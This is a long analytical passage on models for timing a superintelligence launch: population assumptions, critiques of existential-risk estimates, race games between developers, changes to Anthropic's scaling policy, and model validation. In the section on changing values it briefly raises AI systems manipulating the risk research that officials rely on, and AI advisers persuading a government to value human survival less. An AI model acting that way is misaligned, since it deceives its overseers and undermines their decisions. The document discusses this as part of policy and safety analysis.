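A reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper suspected that the launch date in a model like his might never arrive. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and their best strategy is to wait three years before launching. A year later, the people then alive also have 40 years left on average. The reader expected their best strategy to be to wait another three years, and to stay that way every year after.

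In the basic timing model, the best launch date stays the same as time passes. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to $p^{*}$, which depends only on the two death rates and the speed of safety research, and these don't change during the wait. With a 50% risk today and $k=0.1$, the best wait is 9.5 years. A year later the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.5 years, which gives the same launch date.

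That result depends on the constant hazard, under which someone who has waited ten years can expect to live as many more years as when she started, so a closed cohort is no different from a population renewed by births. Real death rates rise with age, but the launch rule still works if $m_0$ is the average death rate at launch. The threshold therefore rises as a cohort ages.

Suppose a closed cohort's death rate starts at 1/40 and rises by about 4% a year, reaching 1/30 in year 7. The launch threshold is then 24%, and the risk falls to that level at about the same time, so the launch comes around year 7. If births instead keep the average death rate at 1/40, the threshold stays at 19% and the launch comes in year 9.5.

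A government that counts only people now alive would therefore plan to launch in year 7. In year 7, a government that counts everyone then alive, including children born since, would prefer to wait. This is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which a decision-maker abandons a plan although she has learned nothing unexpected and still chooses by the same rule. The government would now plan to wait only until about year 9, because the people alive in year 7 will age too. The reader was right that the date can move, but in this example repeated reruns would move it only to year 9.5, a delay of two and a half years.

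In a special case, the launch can be postponed forever. Suppose only healthy 25-year-olds count, and their death rate is already as low as the one Bostrom assumes after a launch. If that rate doubled every eight years as they aged, their best plan would be to launch in about 24 years. But if a new group of 25-year-olds replaced them every year, there would never be a launch, because $p^{*}$ is zero when a launch wouldn't lower the death rate.

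Bostrom mentions a similar possibility in a footnote. If the people who influence the launch are never very old or very sick, they may favour waiting for decades, and a new cohort may then have its own reasons for delay. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this. The prospect of a better life after launch would also limit the delay. If launch made life twice as good and people discounted the future by 3% a year, even the 25-year-olds would launch after about 14.5 years, at a risk of 12%.

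The constant hazard also overstates deaths in the early years, which has a larger effect in this example. At a death rate of 1/40 a year, 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. He chose 1/40 to match people's remaining life expectancy, but most people won't face a death rate that high for decades. The next table shows how much this matters, again with a 50% risk today and $k=0.1$.

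| Death rate at the start | Closed cohort | Population renewed by births |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 a year | Year 7, at a 24% risk | Year 9.5, at a 19% risk |
| 0.8% a year | Year 16, at a 10% risk | Year 20, at a 7% risk |

The second row assumes that ageing raises the closed cohort's death rate to 1.2% by year 16. Using the actual death rate delays the launch by about ten years, while the choice of population changes the date by two to four. (These dates leave out discounting and any improvement in the quality of life.)

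### How many people are still to come

A model that counts later generations needs a forecast of their size. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many estimates greatly exaggerate the value of reducing existential risk. He assumes for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, so he objects to the calculations rather than the ethics.

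He begins with Bostrom's 2013 estimate of at least 100 million lives for a millionth of a percentage point of existential risk, which assumes a billion people on Earth for a billion years. The risk in question is therefore cumulative, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is $r$, the chance of surviving them all is

$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000}$$

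For that chance to be even one in 100 million, $r$ must be below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many of the researchers he discusses put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so a reduction that sounds tiny would require making each century about 100,000 times safer than this one. People alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything the policy doesn't address. People saved from an engineered disease may still die in a nuclear war. If each century of human life has value $v$ and every century carries a total risk $r$, the expected value of the future is

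$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

That is only four centuries' worth of life at a 20% risk, and 99 at 1%. Lowering this century's risk by an amount $f$ adds $fv/r$, so a higher background risk makes the same reduction less valuable. Warning that humanity faces many grave dangers may therefore weaken the case for spending money on any one of them.

Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who consider spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. If that risk is 2% a century, saving a year of life costs 12.5 cents on their assumptions. With a total existential risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to $50, and if the spending makes only the present century safer, it rises to $250. By comparison, the best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100. Thorstad also points out that they estimate the number of catastrophes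 and the number of lives at stake separately, although a future with more catastrophes would contain fewer people.

The third mistake is to assume that humanity will be as numerous as its resources allow. In one estimate that Thorstad discusses, the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that a population of ten billion lasts on Earth for another 500 million years, which gives 50 million billion future lives. But birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most developed countries. The economists Geruso and Spears project only 20 to 30 billion future births if the world settles at 1.66 children per woman. Other work Thorstad cites suggests that wars and famines in the coming decades could also greatly reduce the number of future people, by perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would.

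The problem remains under more optimistic assumptions about population. In a model by Tarsney, humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction is then a better use of money than improving global health if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead need a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.15%.

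### Replies to Thorstad

Critics of the population forecasts can point to groups that still have large families, or to technology that might make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, that children only partly adopt their parents' views on family size, and that washing machines and shorter working hours did not stop the decline. These are good reasons to doubt a quick recovery, but they are much weaker evidence about birth rates in a thousand years. He accepts that long-run forecasts are uncertain and argues only that the expected population is far below the maximum.

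The main reply on background risk is that it may not stay high. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in unusual danger now but will soon become very safe. If the risk in each later century is $q$, lowering this century's risk by $f$ is worth $fv/q$, where $v$ is the value of a century of human life. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is then worth 0.5% of a century of human life if the later risk is 20%, but ten centuries if it is 0.01%. Thorstad agrees that the hypothesis would restore the high values if it were true, but doubts that it is.

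This dispute is central for superintelligence because one argument for launching it is that it would protect humanity from other dangers. The table below shows the go/no-go model's results for different futures. In these runs, future people live 100 years each, a successful launch leaves the background risk unchanged, and that risk also shortens the lives of people alive today.

| Assumption about later generations | Expected future lives | Highest acceptable risk of launching |
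|---|---|---|
| Not counted | None | 97% |
| 1 billion people at a time, 20% background risk a century | 4 billion | 78% |
| Falling birth rates, no background risk | 30 billion | 77% |
| 1 billion at a time, 1% background risk a century | 100 billion | 48% |
| 1 billion at a time, 0.1% background risk a century | 1 trillion | 10% |
| 1 billion at a time for a billion years, no background risk | 10 million billion | 0.001% |

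A reader who knows only that a model "counts future generations" therefore can't tell whether to expect great caution or hardly any. The assumption that a launch changes nothing for later generations matters too. If success lowered the background risk from 1% a century to 0.01%, the limit in the fourth row would rise from 48% to 99%. If birth rates fell but future people also lived 1,400 years after a successful launch, the limit in the third row would rise from 77% to 94%. (As in the original go/no-go model, waiting is not an option here.)

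Thorstad suggests that if earlier models missed three factors as large as these, there are probably others that nobody has noticed. That doubt applies to his own corrections too, since none of them considers how very long lives would affect population size.

### How people born later count

Once a modeller has a forecast of future people, she needs a rule for valuing their lives. On the total view, which Thorstad adopts for his calculations, a life adds value equal to the welfare it contains. On a person-affecting view, creating a happy person has no value in itself. A critical-level view is in between, because a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some fixed level $c$. If $w_i$ is the lifetime welfare of person $i$, the value of a population is

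$$V=\sum_i (w_i-c)$$

Setting $c$ to zero gives the total view. People who already exist are counted under every strategy, so the deduction for them cancels out when a modeller compares strategies.

The next table applies each view to the go/no-go model with 30 billion future people, who live 100 years each in full health.

| View | What the model needs | Highest acceptable risk of launching |
|---|---|---|
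| Person-affecting | The ages and death rates of people who exist now | 97% |
| Critical-level, with $c$ at 70 QALYs | Births and lifetime welfare under each strategy, and a reason for the level | 90% |
| Total | Births and lifetime welfare under each strategy | 77% |

Each view has a serious difficulty. On the total view, an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A critical level avoids this but can make good lives count as a loss. If $c$ were 120 QALYs, each of the 30 billion future people would subtract 20 QALYs from the total, and the model would rank immediate extinction above never launching.

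A model based on a strict person-affecting view counts only people alive today, so it also leaves out children born during the wait. At roughly 130 million births a year, there would be more than a billion of them by year 9.5, and a failed launch would kill them too. A modeller could instead count everyone alive at launch, but the number of people counted would then depend on the strategy. If she added up their years of life, a longer wait would score better partly because it allowed more births. She would then be valuing the creation of new people, which the person-affecting view was meant to avoid.

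Digital minds make the population harder to define. Bostrom's timing paper sets them aside as one of several "arcane" considerations that he thinks are relevant but hard to analyse. Thorstad notes that digital populations could be much larger than human ones. They might also be more likely to approach the maximum possible size, because someone could program them to value expansion. Views that count digital minds fully might therefore put their safety ahead of the welfare of future humans, and Thorstad leaves readers to judge that implication. A modeller who excludes digital minds should say so, because if they do count, a catastrophe that kills every human might not end the population.

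### What a model should report

A model should state who is in the population at each date under each strategy, and give its result for both a closed cohort and an open population. For a launch model, the statement should answer these questions:

- Does the model count people alive today, people alive at launch, or everyone who will ever live?
- Do death rates rise as people age?
- Does the strategy change the number of births, or how long later generations live?
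- How large is the background risk before and after a launch?

A reviewer can check the answers by asking for the number of people alive and their average death rate at several dates under each strategy. With births set to zero, the open population should give the same result as the closed cohort.

A model of an open population has no natural end date. O'Mahony and colleagues report that models of infectious disease often run for a century and usually stop once infection rates stabilise. Discounting makes the omitted years matter less. In an AI model without discounting, the modeller should extend the period until the ranking of strategies stops changing, or report that it never does.

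A model can sometimes leave out people who join the population later. *Optimizing age-based targeting in ice cleat distribution programs*, a model of a Swedish scheme to prevent falls, uses a closed cohort because the scheme gives out cleats only once, so people who joined later would never receive any and their outcomes would be the same with or without it. A launch of superintelligence would affect everyone born afterwards, so a modeller who leaves them out needs a different reason, such as a stated decision to count only people alive today.

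## Decision-makers who change, disagree or cannot bind their successors

Most decision models assume a single decision-maker with fixed values who chooses a strategy and controls it from start to finish. The last section described a government that abandons its launch date because the population has aged. A plan can also fail because a rival acts first, a new government takes office, or the same government changes its goals.

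A health technology agency nearly meets the assumption. When NICE decides whether the health service in England should pay for a drug, no other body makes the same decision, and the service normally carries it out. NICE does change how it values outcomes, as with the new QALY weights, but it does so rarely and in public. It also doesn't have to consider whether another country will rush to release a dangerous version of the drug if England delays.

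Nobody controls when AI is launched. Different actors want different dates, and the best date may be unattainable. Bostrom writes that his timing models nevertheless treat the launch date as something the world can set.

### Two developers and one pause

Suppose developers A and B have each built a powerful AI system, and each can launch now or pause for two years. If either launches now, there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If both pause, the risk is 10%. A successful launch is worth 12 points in total. Developers who launch together get 6 points each, but one who launches first gets 10 and leaves 2 for the other. (Bostrom notes that some people may want AI early for profit, glory or influence.) Multiplying each share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives the expected payoffs:

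| | B pauses | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 5.4, B gets 5.4 | A gets 1.6, B gets 8.0 |
| A launches now | A gets 8.0, B gets 1.6 | A gets 4.8, B gets 4.8 |

A single planner who controlled both developers would make them pause, because the total is 10.8 if both pause and 9.6 if both launch. But each developer does better by launching, whatever the other does. If B pauses, A gets 8.0 by launching and 5.4 by pausing. If B launches, A gets 4.8 by launching and 1.6 by pausing. Both therefore launch, and each gets 4.8 instead of the 5.4 it would get if both paused.

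B will almost certainly launch, so A would lose 3.2 points by pausing and nobody would be safer. If a modeller instead treated B's launch as a chance event with a probability of, say, 50%, a pause by A would appear to raise the expected total from 9.6 to 10.2.

If launching now carries a risk above 46%, a developer does better to pause if it expects the other to pause, but still does better to launch if it expects the other to launch. The outcome then depends on whether each trusts the other to pause, which more research on the 46% figure would not settle.

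A lone pause can increase the risk. Suppose a launch by developer A carries a 20% risk and a launch by the less careful developer B carries 30%. If both are racing and each is equally likely to launch first, the risk is 25%. If A pauses, B launches first and the risk rises to 30%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) likewise argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

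The argument assumes that B's speed doesn't depend on A's. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, it encourages others to race too. If he is right, A's decision to compete has already made B faster, and a model that takes B's speed as given leaves out part of the harm. Any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use Anthropic's argument, and they can't all be right about being more careful.

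### A pledge that lasted 29 months

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

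Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless rivals, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause. It also concedes that it will often not know enough to tell which situation it is in.

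Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements. It chose to rewrite the policy before its models reached the levels at which those requirements would apply.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He thinks a rigid commitment helps if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation correctly, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no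 plausible way to meet the security standards by then without a pause, perhaps of several years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

His case may be right as policy, but a modeller in 2024 who assumed that Anthropic would carry out its pledge would have been wrong. The company dropped the pledge when keeping it began to look very burdensome. It did keep a less burdensome one in May 2025, when, at what it calls a reasonable cost, it activated safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons. A model should therefore make the probability that a company keeps a promise depend on how burdensome that promise is when it falls due.

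Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were minor, but anyone who models "the company follows its policy" needs to say which version they mean.

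### The pauses of late 2026

Anthropic later paused without any rule that clearly required it to. It had clarified in its record of policy changes in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on their successors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular danger.

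Six weeks is short compared with the pauses in Bostrom's models. Even at the fastest rate of safety progress in the four-phase scenario described earlier, a pause of that length would lower a 50% risk only to about 44%. Scripps News gives no end date for the pause on releases.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose on news of the six-week delay. This is some evidence against the assumption that a company always loses by pausing first, but we can infer little from it about how investors would respond to a delay of several years.

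The year's events show that a written policy can overstate or understate how likely a developer is to pause. Anthropic removed its main duty to pause and then paused voluntarily. Its rules may change again, because it also planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development for January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Governments are no easier to predict. In September 2026 Anthropic and several other companies signed a White House accord, promising to police their own AI models. The accord is voluntary, so a modeller should treat it as a statement of intent. Even a binding ten-year American pause would have to survive at least two presidential elections. If it had a 70% chance of surviving each one, its chance of lasting the full ten years would be at most 49%.

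### When values change

Even without an election, a government can abandon a plan because its values have changed, which is different from learning new information. A government that delays a launch after a failed safety test still has the same goals, and a model can include the test result as an event. If AI advisers persuade that government that human survival matters less than it thought, the standard for judging the plan has changed.

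AI can also affect decisions by changing the evidence that decision-makers rely on. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that they might then be able to manipulate it. Officials who relied on manipulated research could approve a launch they would have rejected had they known the facts, even though their values had not changed.

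People may also fail to follow through because they give far more weight to the present than to the near future. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who hesitates at the edge of cold water, as if she discounted the future by about 50% a minute. A government might similarly postpone a launch each time its date arrives.

A modeller has to decide whose values to use when scoring the outcome. If the model uses the values people hold at the time of a launch, it will score the launch as a success even if the AI persuaded everyone to support it. If it uses today's values, it will count moral improvements as losses. The simplest solution is to use today's values for the main result and show how that result changes under other values.

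### Acting now or leaving the choice to successors

A later moment at which others could make the decision is sometimes called a vantage point. The people deciding then will probably know more, but they may have different values and powers. Whether to leave an irreversible choice to them depends on all three differences.

Suppose a government can permanently approve or ban a technology, or leave the decision to its successors. The technology has a 60% chance of being beneficial, worth 100 points, and a 40% chance of being harmful, worth −100. A ban is worth 0. Approving now is worth 60 − 40 = 20 points on average. Successors will know whether the technology is beneficial, so if they share today's values they will approve it only if it is, and waiting is worth 60 points on average. The table shows what happens if they might not share those values.

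| What successors with other values would do | Value of waiting if they are in charge | Chance of shared values needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Approve in every case | 20 | Any |
| Ban in every case | 0 | Over 33% |
| Approve only if the technology is harmful | −40 | Over 60% |

A government can sensibly leave a decision to successors it may disagree with if they will be sufficiently better informed. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) similarly finds that an AI system's greater accuracy or wider reach can make it worthwhile to delegate decisions to it, even when its values differ significantly from the user's. In both cases, the modeller needs to know what the other party would do as well as whether its values differ.

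Giving successors more power can make waiting better or worse. In the last row of the table, let $a$ be the chance that successors share today's values, and let $s$ be the chance that they can carry out an approval if they want to. The value of waiting is

$$W=s\,(100a-40)$$

If $a$ is 70%, waiting is worth $30s$, which beats approving now once $s$ exceeds two-thirds. If $a$ is 30%, waiting is worth $-10s$ and gets worse as the successors gain power. This simple model leaves out how well successors reason and assumes that nobody can reverse the decision. A temporary ban would keep the choice open but leave it to the successors.

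### When successors also pass the decision on

Today's government may be willing to leave a decision to the next one but not to the one after that. Suppose any of the next four governments could decide, and the fourth must if no earlier government has. Each handover brings knowledge worth 3.5 points. Values also drift steadily, and the total loss from this drift, in points, is the square of the number of handovers.

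| Who decides | Gain from knowledge | Loss from different values | Net gain for today's government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's government | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First successor | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second successor | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Third successor | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Fourth successor | 14 | 16 | −2 |

Today's government would most like its second successor to decide, but each successor will weigh the same gains and losses from its own point of view. The third gains 2.5 points by passing the decision to the fourth. The second expects this and gains 3 points by passing the decision on, and the first likewise gains 1.5. If today's government waits, the fourth successor will therefore decide, at a loss of 2 points to today's government. Today's government does better to decide immediately, although it would prefer a decision by any of the first three successors.

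Today's government would gain 3 points if it could bind its second successor to a decision. If it can't, it might launch AI too early or impose too permanent a ban, depending on which looks better today. In a model with one lasting decision-maker, waiting would be the best choice and this problem would not appear.

### Putting follow-through into the model

The easiest remedy is to name the decision-maker, which is already an item on the Philips checklist. "Humanity should wait 9.5 years" doesn't specify who should act. The available strategies depend on whether the advice is for one company, for the United States, or for the United States and China together. Some strategies require both governments to agree. For example, Bostrom suggests that if the two countries were level in the race, both could suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors to check that their biggest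 data centres were idle.

If rivals will react, the model should treat them as players with their own payoffs. Modellers can then also test ways of changing the rivals' behaviour. In the two-developer game, a fine of more than 3.2 points for launching now would make pausing the better choice whatever the other developer did. If the authorities caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 6.4 points. Alternatively, A could bind itself to copy B. B would then get 5.4 points if both paused and 4.8 if both launched, so it would pause. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is partly a commitment of this kind, but it would influence them only if they could see what the company was doing and trusted it not to change the policy.

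The weakness of this remedy is that modellers rarely know a rival's payoffs and may not even agree on the type of game. Karnofsky says he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and he considers it implausible that other developers would slow down too. A modeller can still report how large the advantage of launching first would have to be for a pause to break down, without predicting what anyone will do.

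In a simpler approach, the modeller gives each strategy a probability that the decision-maker will carry it through and describes what happens if they do not. In the earlier example with a 50% risk today, launching now gives a life expectancy of 700 years and waiting 9.5 years gives 899. The next table shows how likely the decision-maker must be to complete the pause for it to be worth starting.

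| How the pause might fail | Life expectancy if it fails (years) | Chance of follow-through needed |
|---|---|---|
| It ends after two years, and the risk has fallen as planned | 789 | None |
| It ends after two years in a rushed launch at a 60% risk | 535 | 45% |
| It becomes permanent | 40 | 77% |

A pause can therefore be worth starting even if it is later broken. In the first row, two years of safety work would still be better than none. In the other two rows, a planner who ignored the chance of failure could easily make things worse.

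The chance of follow-through can also change which pause is best. If follow-through is certain, waiting 9.5 years gives 899 years and waiting five gives 866. If the longer pause has a 60% chance of lasting and the shorter one 80%, and either would fail as in the second row, the longer pause gives about 753 years and the shorter one about 800. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but leaving them out is equivalent to assuming that both pauses are certain to last.

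Laws and treaties can make follow-through more likely, but they reduce flexibility. A government can keep more flexibility by binding itself to a rule based on test results instead of a fixed date. But Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. A government can usually end a pause, but a launch of superintelligence may be impossible to reverse. This is a reason to pause when today's decision-makers expect to learn a lot and have some trust in their successors.

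### The ideal planner as a benchmark

Defenders of single-planner models can say that these are political problems, and that people should first work out what would be best. This argument has considerable merit, because without the planner's answer nobody could tell that the two developers together lose 1.2 points by failing to cooperate, or how much it would be worth spending on a treaty. Bostrom also argues that knowing whether slower AI progress is desirable helps in judging policies with other main purposes, such as limits on chip exports or taxes on data centres, because they would probably slow it too.

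But a benchmark doesn't show which way one actor should move. When one condition for the ideal outcome cannot be met, moving closer to the ideal in other respects may make things worse, which economists call the problem of the second best. In the example with a careless rival, the ideal was for both developers to pause, but the risk rose from 25% to 30% when only the careful one paused.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI development depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the picture of it as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. A single-planner model can include these choices only by assuming that one body makes them all. It then calculates the best result that developers and governments could achieve by acting together. Advising any one of them requires a second calculation in which the others make their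 own decisions.

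## Checking a model whose catastrophe has never happened

A model can have a clear perspective, a full list of strategies and realistic decision-makers, and still be wrong about the world. Modellers usually check for such errors by comparing a model's predictions with what happens, as an insurer might compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no such records for catastrophes caused by AI. Jackson and colleagues point out in their account of the 2026 workshop that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to compare it with, yet these models are meant to help people avoid those outcomes.

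Years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about which risk model is right. If one model puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, the first gives a 90% chance of ten safe years and the second gives 99%. Someone who initially thought the two models equally likely to be right would, after ten safe years, favour the second by only 52 to 48.

### Five kinds of validity

*Model transparency and validation* (Eddy, Hollingworth and Caro, 2012) recommends the five kinds of validity mentioned earlier. *Validation of the Prevention Impacts Simulation Model (PRISM)* defines them in a test of a model of public health policies. An AI risk model can meet some of them.

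| Kind of validity | The check | Can an AI risk model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Outside experts find the structure, sources, formulas and results plausible | Partly, because experts disagree about the mechanisms |
| Internal | The calculations are correct (verification) | Yes |
| Cross | The results agree with those of other models of the same problem | Partly, because few models have independent structures |
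| External | The results match real data | Only for parts of the model, such as the success rate of phishing |
| Predictive | The model's forecasts match what happens later | Only for intermediate events, not for the catastrophe |

Health models often lack predictive validity too. *Decision models in type 2 diabetes mellitus*, a systematic review, found that none of 14 studies had demonstrated it. The PRISM team skipped this test because nobody had followed the effects of the policies for ten years or more. So the absence of this test doesn't disqualify a model, but a diabetes modeller can at least test the other parts of the model against plenty of data. *Comparative effectiveness of nature-based social prescribing to alleviate loneliness in Spain* describes a recent model that predicted slightly longer lives than national statistics show. The modellers attributed the difference to the fact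 that everyone in the model started free of disease.

Cross validity, or agreement with other models, provides limited reassurance about a model of AI catastrophe because the models may share a structure. Froolow, who built the race model, searched for models of AI catastrophe with explicit steps and probabilities and found eleven. These were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put new probabilities into its structure, so all eleven could have agreed and still omitted the same event.

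### Checking the arithmetic first

Verification doesn't require a catastrophe to have happened, so modellers have little excuse for skipping it. An error in Houlden's extension of Jones's growth model shows what verification can catch. The extension, a forum post that shares the title *The AI Dilemma* with Jones's paper, adds ordinary economic growth and the option of a pause during which AI becomes safer. Houlden concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly during it and the planner had a low discount rate or a utility function with little curvature.

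In August 2025, Houlden added a notice that the code behind the table of best pauses had found local instead of global optima. A local optimum is better than nearby options but may not be the best overall. With corrected code, the best pause is longer than zero in some cases. Houlden linked to that code but left the original table in place, so readers who skip the notice will still get the old result.

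Rebuilding the model from its description shows how such an error could arise. In the version below, consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs and 2% otherwise. The yearly risk of extinction from running the AI starts at 1% and falls at a rate of 20% a year during the pause. Utility has a curvature of 2, and the discount rate is 2%.

| Length of pause | Best time to run the AI afterwards | Welfare (100 = never running it) |
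|---|---|---|
| None | Never run it | 100.0 |
| 2 years | Never run it | 100.0 |
| 5 years | 3.9 years | 100.3 |
| 10 years | 12.6 years | 101.4 |
| 18 years | 26.8 years | 102.0 |
| 30 years | 48.4 years | 101.5 |

Consider a computer search that starts from "no pause, never run the AI" and tries small changes. Running the AI briefly at today's risk lowers welfare. Pausing for a few months changes nothing if the AI never runs afterwards. The search therefore stops at 100, although a pause of about 18 years would score 102. (Houlden's search may have gone wrong in a different way.)

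The simplest test is to calculate welfare for a wide range of pauses and running times, as in the table, and check that none beats the supposed optimum. Starting the search from several points would probably also work. A tester could instead try an extreme value, without reading the code. If a year of research removed nearly all the risk, the best plan would include a pause, so an answer of "no pause" would reveal the fault.

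Houlden's own results allowed another check. Houlden also calculated the effect of a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk by 5% or 10%, which is almost the same as a fall of 10% or 20% a year. The best pause could therefore never do noticeably worse than the six-month one. This comparison takes little work, but it would miss an error like the one in the rebuilt model, where only long pauses help.

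### Average inputs and the spread of results

Even when a model's arithmetic is right, its inputs may be uncertain. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* argues that forecasters handled this uncertainty badly and so overestimated the danger. It surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about an adapted version of Carlsmith's six-step chain. Their average answers were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, which multiply to 18.7%.

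Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. He summarised them with a single figure of 1.6%, less than a tenth of the first estimate.

Two steps are enough to show what happens. Suppose experts are equally likely to answer 10% or 90% for each. The average answer is 50%, so the product of the averages is 25%. Picking answers at random gives four equally likely results:

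| First step | Second step | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The average of the four is still 25%, but three of them are below 10% and the median is 9%. One low answer makes the product low, even if the answer to the other question is high. Bates is right about this mechanism and right that a single average hides it.

### Objections to the "dissolving" conclusion

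The main objection is that people deciding what to do about the risk should use the average, not the typical result. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI risk*, gave the example of a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. The average is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The same method gives about a 9% chance of winning this bet, so someone who relied on it would wrongly turn the bet down.

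Another reader showed that the 1.6% conflicts with the rest of Bates's results. Bates's simulation gave a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability.

The 18.7% and 1.6% are also different kinds of figure. Bates had averaged the answers to each question using the geometric mean of odds too, which gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%. With ordinary averages, the six steps multiply to 9.7%, and the ordinary average of the simulated results is also about 9.7%, so adding uncertainty did not change the average risk.

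*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains why. It describes a version of Carlsmith's model built in Analytica, a program that displays a model as a diagram and lets users change its inputs. When a user adds more and more uncertainty around Carlsmith's estimates, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean barely moves. For any two uncertain inputs $x$ and $y$,

$$E[xy]=E[x]\,E[y]+\mathrm{cov}(x,y)$$

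The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two tend to be high or low together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages.

The apparent reassurance also reverses if the model lists conditions for survival instead of steps to catastrophe. In the two-step example, suppose humanity survives only if two things go right, each with a probability of 10% or 90%. The median chance of survival is then 9%, so the median risk is 91%. Uncertainty about the inputs can therefore lower or raise the median risk depending on how the model is framed, so the median is a poor guide here.

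Bates accepts that his method is very sensitive to correlated inputs. If some respondents tend to give low answers throughout and others high ones, the average risk is higher than independent sampling suggests, as in the earlier example of hacking groups. His survey shows some sign of this. Five people gave one answer below 10% and another five gave two or more, when he would have expected only about one person to give two or more by chance. His result also depends heavily on extreme answers. When he left them out at a reader's suggestion, his estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He called this an important limitation that he had overlooked.

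### When the spread is useful

Bates replied that the argument over averages missed his main point, that people should look at the whole spread of results. He compared the problem to buying a house with a 10% yearly chance of fire. A builder then tells you that the chance is 50% if Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't. You would want to find out who did the wiring.

This is a good argument for learning more. The information is valuable because it could change the decision, like the perfect safety test in the launch-or-rebuild example. You might rewire the house if Smith did the work and leave it alone if he didn't.

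The house example works because the spread comes from a fact that the owner can discover. The spread in Bates's survey comes from disagreement between respondents, which may not reflect anything that research could discover. One commenter imagined two people who both give a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first thinks it depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks AI is either easy to make safe, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. The second person could learn a great deal from research and the first almost nothing, but the survey would not distinguish them. A modeller who wants to know the value of research therefore has to ask experts what they might learn, as well as how likely a catastrophe is.

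### Running rival structures

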